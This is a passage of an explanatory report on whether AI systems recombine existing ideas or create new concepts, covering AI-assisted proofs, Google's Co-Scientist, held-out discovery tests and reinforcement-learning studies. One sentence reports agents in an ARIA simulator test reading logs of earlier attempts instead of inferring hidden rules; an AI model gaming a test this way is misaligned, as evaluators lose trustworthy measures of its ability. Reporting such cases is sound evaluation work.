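2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push these sums above the limit somewhere in such a stretch, so there is no such zero.
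3. A known symmetry pairs any zero on the left with one on the right, so every zero lies on the line.

The last two steps use well-understood methods, and all the difficulty is in the upper limit. The tools for that are also established, including theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of number systems. The proof uses these tools on an unusual scale, with chains of about √*x* theta lifts, or about a million for *x* = 10^12.

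Number theorists have so far said more about how much existing mathematics the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis uses than about any new concepts in it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first look suggested that it uses much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Two other number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, discussed what the proof's new ideas might lead to, though a new idea can be a new combination of old concepts.

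Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist who repeated the computer checks, has done some of the most detailed work on reading the proof. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. It also lists the published results that the Lean code uses. The proof may contain a new concept if some of the thirteen statements only make sense after a reader has learned a new kind of object, but existing concepts will have been enough if all thirteen can be proved in the same classical terms.

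Until that work is finished, nobody can say whether the proof's novelty is combinatorial or transformational. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The early evidence suggests that the proof is an enormous combination, but that evidence comes from people who have identified the parts without yet understanding how they fit together.

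### The verdicts so far

In the table, the vocabulary question applies to each proof, because people had already stated all these problems in the old vocabulary. When a result is an example, the proof is the argument that the example works.

| Result | Ingredients in the literature? | Old vocabulary enough? | Accepted rule dropped? | New concepts for experts? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
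| Cap sets, FunSearch (December 2023) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Exploratory |
| Unit distances (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No, but geometers had to learn number theory | Combinatorial |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Exploratory |
| Quantum parallel repetition (August) | Probably | Probably | None known | Probably not | Combinatorial |
| Fluids with an outside force (September) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Exploratory |
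| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (October) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Combinatorial |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | Not all, since the code is new | No, the code needs defining | Unclear | Possibly | Exploratory or transformational |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Mostly, on a first look | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Undecided, perhaps combinatorial |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | Apparently | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Undecided, perhaps combinatorial |

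Experts understand six of these results well enough for a fairly firm verdict, and none of the six is transformational. This is consistent with the premise that models mainly recombine, but six results produced by people could easily include no transformational ones either. If 1% of human results are transformational, six would include none 94% of the time. Even at 13%, the highest of the base rates from patents and drugs, six would include none 43% of the time. Famous open problems probably require new concepts more often than ordinary research does, so the absence of transformational results is somewhat stronger evidence than these figures imply. Six results are still too few to show that models differ from people.

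The order in which people come to understand proofs also biases the sample. They understand proofs that use familiar concepts first, so a proof with a new concept would stay undecided the longest. A survey of understood AI results would therefore find mostly recombination even if models sometimes produced new concepts. Forecasters can correct for this by drawing a random sample from the October release and waiting until experts understand every result in it.

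### New concepts and bad writing

In October and November, experts could no longer immediately see what a model had done. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that apparently no human had understood more than a few of the proofs. This removes one argument for the claim that AI mathematics is conceptually stale, but doesn't refute it, because a proof can be unreadable for reasons other than new concepts.

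Moshkovitz complains in messages that the paper's citations are often irrelevant and that it is impossible to read without help from AI. When Moshkovitz asked Astra for two basic properties of the noise test, the model had to assemble them from claims all over the paper. A better writer could fix these faults without changing the mathematics. The code would remain, so it is better evidence of novelty than the confusing writing around it.

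Length is an even poorer guide. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version of the Riemann proof is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Alpöge admitted deliberately making the proof long once it was clear that nobody could read it, and expects most of it to prove unnecessary. A shortened version existed by November 25.

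The Lean code may not express the same ideas as the written paper. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean version of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluids with friction, doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but a judge who classifies the result by reading the paper may be classifying an argument that no computer has checked.

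If experts can't follow an AI proof, that is only weak evidence that it contains a new concept. Suppose that 10% of AI proofs contain one, that experts at first fail to follow 90% of those, and that they also fail to follow 60% of the rest because models write badly. Out of 1,000 proofs, 90 will then be unreadable and contain a new concept, and 540 will be unreadable without one. An unreadable proof therefore has a 14% chance of containing a new concept, hardly more than the initial 10%. A proof that experts follow immediately has a chance of less than 3%, so the skeptics' test does give good evidence against a new concept when a proof is easy to read.

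Rewriting a proof is more informative, because specialists who simplify a strange proof can see whether the strange part is still there. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for connecting all the points of a network with the smallest total edge weight, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, and checked, simplified and clarified the treatment themselves. If the unique games proof still needs the recursive code after several people have simplified it, and if others begin to use the code elsewhere, the case for a new concept will be much stronger.

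Moshkovitz suspects that another proof may exist, based on a more natural code. Such a proof would show that the theorem didn't need the strange code, which bears on the premise that some research requires new concepts. The model would still have invented the strange code, so a forecaster should still count that as evidence about whether models mainly recombine existing ideas.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects people to need years to distill the Riemann proof. Tao, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ranks three results announced on the same day by how "digested" they are. The most digested is a readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that frictionless flows can break down even when no outside force acts on them, and the least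 digested is the Riemann proof.

### The missing count of failures

Companies publish the problems that their models solve, but rarely the ones on which the models fail. Tao warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in the spring (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). Aaronson made the same point about the unit distance result. Brown confirmed in August that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, but said it had not spent much on each.

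Omitting failed attempts distorts cost estimates. OpenAI estimated that the computation needed to find its ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. If it had tried 200 problems at that price and solved only these ten, each solution would have cost $4,000. That would still be cheap, but a forecast of how fast such systems could work through a field would change by a factor of twenty.

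Reporting only successes also hides what models cannot do. Suppose a company tries 1,000 problems, 100 of which need a new concept. A model that solves a tenth of each kind will have 100 successes, including ten with new concepts. Another model might also have 100 successes by solving a ninth of the ordinary problems and none of the others. The two lists of successes would look much alike for years, since the ten that differ would be the hardest to understand. A full list of attempts could reveal the difference sooner if the second model's failures clustered in areas where people are still looking for the right concepts.

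Even a full list of failures would quickly become outdated. In August the failures included Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved less than four months later. A failure shows only what a particular model could not do with a particular amount of effort, so a useful record would give the date, model and budget of every attempt.

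### Who chooses the problems

People posed every famous problem in this record using concepts they already had, so those concepts are enough to state the theorem, and a new concept can appear only in the proof. The choice of subject also matters. Erdős left long lists of short, precise questions, many in combinatorics, and models are good at working through them. In May the mathematician Thomas Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a much more abstract field where people value general frameworks more than answers to isolated questions.

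People sometimes chose the approach too. According to Torres, most of the October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he started the search in an easier setting and then steered it toward another where he thought two ideas might combine. He says a key suggestion late in the proof came from Claude. If the proof turns out to contain a new concept, someone will have to look through those months of work to find out whether it came from Claude.

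### Proving theorems and building theories

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and develop theories that make whole families of questions easier. Proving a theorem can require new theory too, as Physics World notes of Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. But no verifier exists for a theory, because a theory isn't simply right or wrong, as a proof is. It succeeds only if it keeps turning up naturally in other people's problems, which can take decades to become clear. François Charton, an engineer at the company Axiom Math, told the magazine in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now".

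The results since then leave that claim largely untested. A company that asks a model to settle a conjecture gets a proof or a failure, and neither shows much about whether the model could have written a good theory. Developers also have less reason to ask for theories, because they can't easily score them in training or announce them as achievements. Some of the gap between proving and theory building may therefore reflect what people have asked for. The rest may be a real weakness, which would tend to persist because proofs are easier to score in training.

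Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs as its residue. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument must give people insight to count as a proof. Under that definition, AI has proved much less than the headlines suggest. But the definition depends on what readers have gained so far. A forecaster wants to know what the system produced, and an argument that nobody understands yet could still contain a new concept.

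Lean offers one way to look for theories that nobody requested. By Rubinstein's count, the Riemann proof depends on 1,484,729 declarations, some of which define objects while others prove statements about them. Most of the definitions will be bookkeeping or standard mathematics that earlier Lean users had already written down. But if later work on other problems keeps using a definition that first appeared in an AI proof, mathematicians will have adopted it much as they adopt a good human concept. Such reuse would be easy to count, and the count would not depend on anyone's opinion of how strange the original proof looked.

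## Testing for new theories in the natural sciences

Success in mathematics may not carry over to the natural sciences, where researchers have nothing as fast or reliable as a proof checker. A biologist with a promising hypothesis has to design an experiment, wait for cells to grow, and rule out other explanations of the result. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) that validating a hypothesis from an AI system can take decades. Developers therefore can't score millions of hypotheses in training, as they can with proofs. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best possible experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard both to find and to verify.

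Even good data may not distinguish a new theory from an old one. In 1887 the physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular paths. They expected a small difference caused by Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but they didn't find it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected difference. Einstein later explained the result without an ether. A grader scoring the two theories by how well they fit this experiment would have rated them equal.

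A new theory also has to make predictions that scientists can test with new measurements. General relativity implied that the sun bends starlight by a particular amount, so astronomers traveled to observe the 1919 eclipse and test this. A system that explains only the data people give it has not yet made such a prediction.

### A hypothesis about gene transfer

The best-known test of an AI system's scientific hypotheses involves Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini language model that propose, criticize, rank and revise ideas. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tried it in early 2025. The college's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that they asked a question they had already answered in the laboratory because new answers might take years to validate.

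The question was about phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell filled with DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, and most phages can enter only a few kinds. In *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, O'Hare describes smaller genetic elements called cf-PICIs, which are parasites of phages. They build their own shells but have no tails of their own, yet they occur in more than 200 bacterial species. Penadés's group had discovered that cf-PICIs take tails from different species of phage, and each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria.

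Two days later, the co-scientist returned its top hypothesis, that cf-PICIs use the tails of different phages. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that this hypothesis had not appeared anywhere else. But the group had published a paper in 2023 about how these elements take phage tails, and the system had access to it, according to the New Scientist article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*. In 2023 the group thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later found that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

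To check a case like this for leaks, a forecaster can break the answer into its ingredients and look for each one in what the system could have read:

| Ingredient of the answer | Available to the system? |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs occur in many bacterial species | Yes, in the question |
| They build shells but need tails from phages | Yes, in the group's work of 2023 |
| The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter | Yes, standard knowledge |
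| They can take tails from outside the cell, including those of other phage species | No, the group had not published this |

The system therefore had to connect the first three facts and extend tail stealing to a wider range of phages. That is a much smaller step than working out the mechanism from nothing.

Leaks can also come from how people select the material. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* reports that the system received the group's research question, introduction and reference list. People who already knew the answer had written that introduction and chosen those references, so the selection may have pointed toward tails even if no single document revealed the answer. A better test would use an introduction written before the discovery and run the system with and without the 2023 paper. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London told the magazine that replicating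 the study would require working with Google, so outsiders can't easily run such a test.

Having the ingredients of the answer was not enough for every AI system to find it. Penadés's group tried other systems then on the market, and none found the answer. Some failed even when the group gave them the paper that described it.

The hypothesis is combinatorial by the four questions about ingredients, vocabulary, rules and new concepts. Microbiologists could state it in terms they already used, and it required few new concepts. It contradicted one group's working assumption about where the tails came from, but not a rule of the field. The New Scientist article suggests that the system may have overlooked this assumption. A record of its reasoning could help show whether it did, or whether it noticed the assumption and argued against it, which would be more impressive.

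The system's other hypotheses may be better evidence of originality. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Sparks of original thought*, Penadés said the system had offered four more hypotheses, all of which made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That hypothesis could not have been leaked to the system, because nobody had it yet. But the ideas it combined might still have been in the literature, and the group would have to do experiments to find out whether it was right.

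### Results from the laboratory

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests. The system has agents debate hypotheses and rates each hypothesis on the results, much as chess players are rated. Over 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent more computing time. The later hypotheses won more debates, but this doesn't show that more of them were true. For 11 goals, experts gave the system's proposals average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

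One set of proposals was tested in the laboratory. To find existing drugs that might treat other diseases, the system searched 78,200 possible pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukemia, oncologists chose which of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test on cell lines. Several drugs and combinations selectively killed leukemia cells at concentrations relevant to patients. Like FunSearch's cap sets, these results are exploratory because they came from searching a fixed space. It is also unclear how much of the success came from the system and how much from the oncologists' selection.

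A similar test on liver fibrosis shows that an idea can work in the laboratory without being new. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested drugs on small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue. Two of the three drugs the AI system chose showed promise, and neither of the two Peltz chose did, although more published evidence supported his. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. According to the same article, Google announced about 40 "new materials" in 2023, made with help from its GNoME system. Robert Palgrave of University College London later found that none of them was new.

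OpenAI took a different approach with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs an automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed experiments with a jellyfish protein that glows green. The team chose the protein because its glow gives a fast and unambiguous signal, which is about as close as biology gets to a verifier. Designing better experiments with a standard protein is exploratory too. The choice also illustrates a likely bias in the evidence, since developers will get results soonest on questions they can score quickly, and those questions usually already have accepted measurements.

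Anthropic (2026) describes an example from theoretical physics, OpenAI's February 2026 work on amplitudes. Physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. People found the problem, and a model simplified a complicated formula and generalized it. Physicists have since used the approach to calculate amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity. The main physical result was that a certain amplitude is not zero, which would have been interesting even without the simpler formula. The model's contribution was exploratory, since it found a simple form within mathematics that physicists already accepted.

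In all these cases, people chose the problem and the standard of success. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the developers of Co-Scientist and of a second multi-agent system intend a scientist to stay involved throughout. These results therefore can't show whether a system would have formed a new theory if the problem had needed one.

### Holding out a known discovery

In a held-out discovery test, researchers train a model on what people knew before a discovery and check whether it can make the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long suggested general relativity as the target. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asks whether a system could have come up with relativity using the information Einstein had. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports a more specific version from February 2026, in which developers would train a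 system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could independently derive something like the general relativity of 1915.

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a discovery that changed its field's rules, judged against a textbook of the time, and that people had enough evidence to make. It helps to include some combinatorial discoveries as well. A model that finds those but not the others has a more specific weakness than a model that finds nothing.

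2. Cut the training data at a date. The date determines how much remains to be discovered. Einstein proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that the sun bends starlight. A cutoff at the end of 1911 would therefore give the model the first steps toward the answer, and a cutoff in 1906 would make the test much harder.

3. Remove leaks. Old books can have modern prefaces, and library records can give the wrong date. Later training is another risk, because modern people or models may write the examples. One check uses surprise, defined as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. If descriptions of events after the cutoff surprise the model no more than descriptions of earlier events, later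 text has probably got into the data.

4. Set the task without revealing the answer. Asking for a theory in which gravity curves space would give away the central idea. Even asking for a new theory of gravity tells the model which problem to work on.

5. Judge the output. Judges should see all of the model's attempts, since one correct theory among ten thousand means much less if the model can't pick it out. They should also read its theories mixed with rival theories from the period, without knowing which are which.

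General relativity has the advantage that it can be checked numerically. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives the extra turn per orbit as 6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, and *a* and *e* describe the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury this is 5.02 × 10^−7 radians per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 orbits it completes in a century. The formula has no number that could be adjusted to fit the observation.

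A theorist may also need new data. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. In their version, experts serve as the system's research assistants. When the system asks for an experiment, they supply the result if people at the time had it or could have obtained it. This tests whether the system can work out what to measure.

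Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that language models would pass such a test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but lack a way to generate new explanatory hypotheses. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had so little data to generalize from. However, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

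Given that concession, testers could run the test with increasing amounts of help. The model could start with only the literature of the time, then receive the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and then the rest of Einstein's assumptions. If it still failed, the testers could give it a textbook on general relativity and a research task that a graduate student could do. A model that succeeded only once it had the assumptions would be weak at forming concepts. A model that failed even with the textbook would also have trouble learning and using them.

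### Models trained on old text

Published models of this kind are much smaller than Hassabis's test would require. *Talkie* describes a model of the same name, built by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. It has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* reports that the team studied how far the model could extrapolate by measuring the probabilities it assigned to text, giving it programming tests, and comparing it with a "modern twin". The work also revealed problems with data leakage.

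The test in that article's title won't work with Talkie, because Einstein published general relativity in 1915 and people had written about it widely by 1930. Suitable targets for this model would include nuclear fission, discovered in 1938, and Alan Turing's abstract computing machine of 1936.

An earlier cutoff leaves a model less text to learn from. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes TimeCapsuleLLM, a hobby project by the student Hayk Grigorian that used 90 gigabytes of text published in London between 1800 and 1875. Its output isn't consistently coherent, so nobody could learn much from its failure to discover electromagnetic waves.

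In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, then ask existing models to reconstruct the solutions. This is much cheaper than training a new model and works with the strongest models, but a model may recognize a familiar solution behind the new wording. A failure is therefore quite informative and a success is hard to interpret, whereas a success would be the informative result for a small model trained on old text.

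### Planetary orbits and other simulated worlds

Researchers can also prevent leaks by training a model only on simulated data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a model that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be but could not explain why they moved as they did. Newton's law explained the orbits and also applied to many other problems.

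Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A model that had organized its predictions around masses and distances should have learned this law from a few examples. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the others poorly.

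The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's predicted forces. For five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When a comparison model received the true masses, velocities and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

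The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around the sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The positions were also coarse, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 steps covering 100 times the distance from Earth to the sun, so a step was about 0.014 of that distance. In our solar system, even Jupiter shifts the sun by only about 0.005 of it. The model may therefore have had no good way to infer the planets' masses, which could explain some of the strange formulas. But the positions do reveal the distance *r*, and three of the five formulas don't include it.

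A test with the board game Othello suggests why the model fell short. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next move and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The models had learned enough about the board to predict moves, and their training did not reward learning more. Similarly, a model can predict an orbit from the shape of its path without representing the force that causes it.

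This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a general theory. It is weaker evidence about language models, which were trained on text about forces, can do algebra, and can propose experiments. The orbit model had only coordinates, whereas Newton could also draw on Galileo's work on falling bodies. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravitation from orbits. Like Zahavy's concession, this suggests that finding a law is much easier once someone has supplied the right concepts.

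Agents can at least run experiments in a simulated world. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, tests whether agents can find a simulator's hidden rules (ARIA, 2026). In early runs, some agents tried to read visible logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from fresh evidence. So removing a discovery from the training data is not enough if the agent can find it elsewhere.

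### What a small model's failure shows

A small model could fail a held-out test simply because it is small. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie was trained on. Much of the skill of today's leading models at long arguments also comes from reinforcement learning. A historical model would need the same kind of training, with exercises that contain no modern concepts.

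Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model as large as today's best could pass the test. A small model might have a 1% chance of passing if the large model could, and no chance otherwise. If the small model fails, the forecaster's estimate should fall only to about 49.7%. A success would raise it to nearly 100%, provided the testers had ruled out leaks.

A historical model's failure to find a theory is easier to interpret alongside a modern twin, a model of the same size and design trained on modern text that describes the discovery. If the twin can't use the theory to solve problems, the historical model's failure probably reflects its size. If the twin can, and the historical model handles other problems from its own period, the failure is stronger evidence about the historical model's ability to discover new theories.

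Making a historical model much larger would be difficult, because the supply of text from before 1911 is limited and adding text generated by modern models risks leaking later knowledge. Testers could instead test a leading model on a discovery made after its training data ends, as Epoch AI did with a training method that the models it tested had not seen. This allows full-scale tests, but only on discoveries from the last year or two, few of which will have changed a field's rules.

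## Deciding whether the present pattern will last

Tests of existing models show what those models can do, but a forecast for 2029 is about models that nobody has trained yet. To judge whether those models will also mostly recombine existing ideas, a forecaster needs some idea of why current models do. The pattern is a poor reason to expect late automation if developers could change its cause next year, and a much better one if the cause is inherent in the whole approach to building them.

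People usually suggest four causes for the present pattern. Models learn by predicting likely text, developers reward them for answers that a verifier can check, the models learn poorly from few examples, and they normally keep no lasting memory between tasks. Researchers have tested the effects of prediction and reward directly, but there is less evidence about learning from few examples and about memory, which may matter more.

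### Predicting likely text

A model trained to predict likely words can still have unlikely ideas, because the likely continuation of an unusual premise is unusual too. A more specific worry is that learning to predict one word at a time keeps a model from planning an idea as a whole. To write the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers," for example, the writer has to think of "sneakers" first, though the word comes last.

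*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four toy tasks with this structure. Two imitate combinational creativity. The model learns a network of linked symbols, then in one task produces two "siblings" followed by a "parent" linked to both, and in the other produces three symbols that all link to one another. The other two tasks imitate exploratory creativity. The model writes a scrambled list of links that would form a single loop in one task, or a single line in the other, when put in order. The score is the share of outputs that fit the pattern, do not appear in the training data, and do not repeat one another.

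The sibling task shows how ordinary training can go wrong. When the model learns to predict the parent, it can already see both siblings, so it only has to look up the parent they share. Because of this shortcut, training no longer pushes the model toward the better method, which is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. The model instead has to learn which sibling can follow which. With *m* parents that have *n* children each, there are about *mn*² such pairs but only *mn* parent-child links. For 10 parents with 100 children each, that is about 100,000 pairs to learn instead of 1,000 links.

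Nagarajan and colleagues then changed the training objective to make the model also predict all the symbols of an answer at once, without seeing the earlier ones. With this change, a Google model with two billion parameters scored nearly five times as high on the combinational tasks and copied its training data much less. Diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several passes, scored up to five times higher than next-word models of similar size.

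This result concerns how much data a model needs, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. They did not study transformational creativity. The weakness they found is in combination itself, so it can't explain why models would be good at combination but bad at transformation. Larger models seem to have largely overcome it anyway, since nearly all of the 35 models in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* scored above the human participants.

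Models that reason in writing before they answer can also get around the problem by writing "sneakers" in their notes before they compose the question. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that this is an efficient way to search through very many candidates, but they did not test it. Next-word prediction therefore gives only a weak reason to expect the present pattern to last.

### Reinforcement learning and new abilities

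Reward is a more serious candidate, and the dispute about it depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and its average pass@256 is nearly 100%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its pass@1 has nearly tripled to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50% because it can no longer solve B.

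Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics:

| | Before training | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9% | 42.5% |
| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2% | 64.3% |
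| New problems, pass@1 | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| New problems, pass@256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest. A version that other researchers had trained further solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to six of the hardest contest problems it had solved, and for five of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

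Their explanation is that a model can learn only from what it tries. A program that learns Go can start with random moves and still win some games, but random departures from a language model's habits nearly always produce nonsense. Reward therefore strengthens some of the model's habits at the expense of others. The base model did learn to solve new problems when it was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, a method called distillation. So a small model can learn new methods if something else supplies them.

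*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model learns little or nothing from the hardest problems under a common training method. The method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the problem has no effect on the model. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time.

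Mingjie Liu and colleagues were more optimistic in *ProRL* (2025), reporting that reinforcement learning does expand the set of problems a model can solve if developers run it for longer and control it carefully. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the reported expansion was largest where the starting model was weak. This would partly reconcile the two results, since a base model that already solves most problems within 256 attempts leaves little for reinforcement learning to add.

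### The replies of 2026

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models, including ProRL v2, with the models they started from. Developers usually limit how much a model may write, and a model that runs out of space scores zero. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its attempts. These newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and about five of these successes held up. Under Yang's main method of splitting the gains, ProRL v2's entire gain on physics came from finishing within the limit.

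Two other papers report similar results. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that during training, more questions lost all their correct solutions than gained a first one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a very cheap replication on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence, because it would amount to a single problem on a 30-problem test.

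*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. The proof treats a model as a set of strategies whose probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one strategy solves 60% of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and the model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. If training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, pass@1 rises to 58%, but success on the second group of problems falls from 50% to 10%. The loss is avoidable if some strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem. More importantly for a forecast, the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that reinforcement never adds new ones in real training.

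Some evidence points the other way. *AuXSpec* describes a 27-billion-parameter model that turns informal descriptions of programs into checks a computer can run. Given up to 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the model could solve 33 only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. Cai and colleagues found mixed effects from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by half a percentage point, but for Qwen3-8B it rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on one contest. Yang's results suggest that some of that rise could come from the model learning to finish its answers.

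Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. Of the 538 test problems that the base models could not solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. But the trained models could no longer solve 38 problems that the base models had solved, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350. The teacher also supplied the new methods, so this result doesn't show that a model can discover them alone, as a leading model at the limit of human knowledge would have to do.

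### When sharpening is enough

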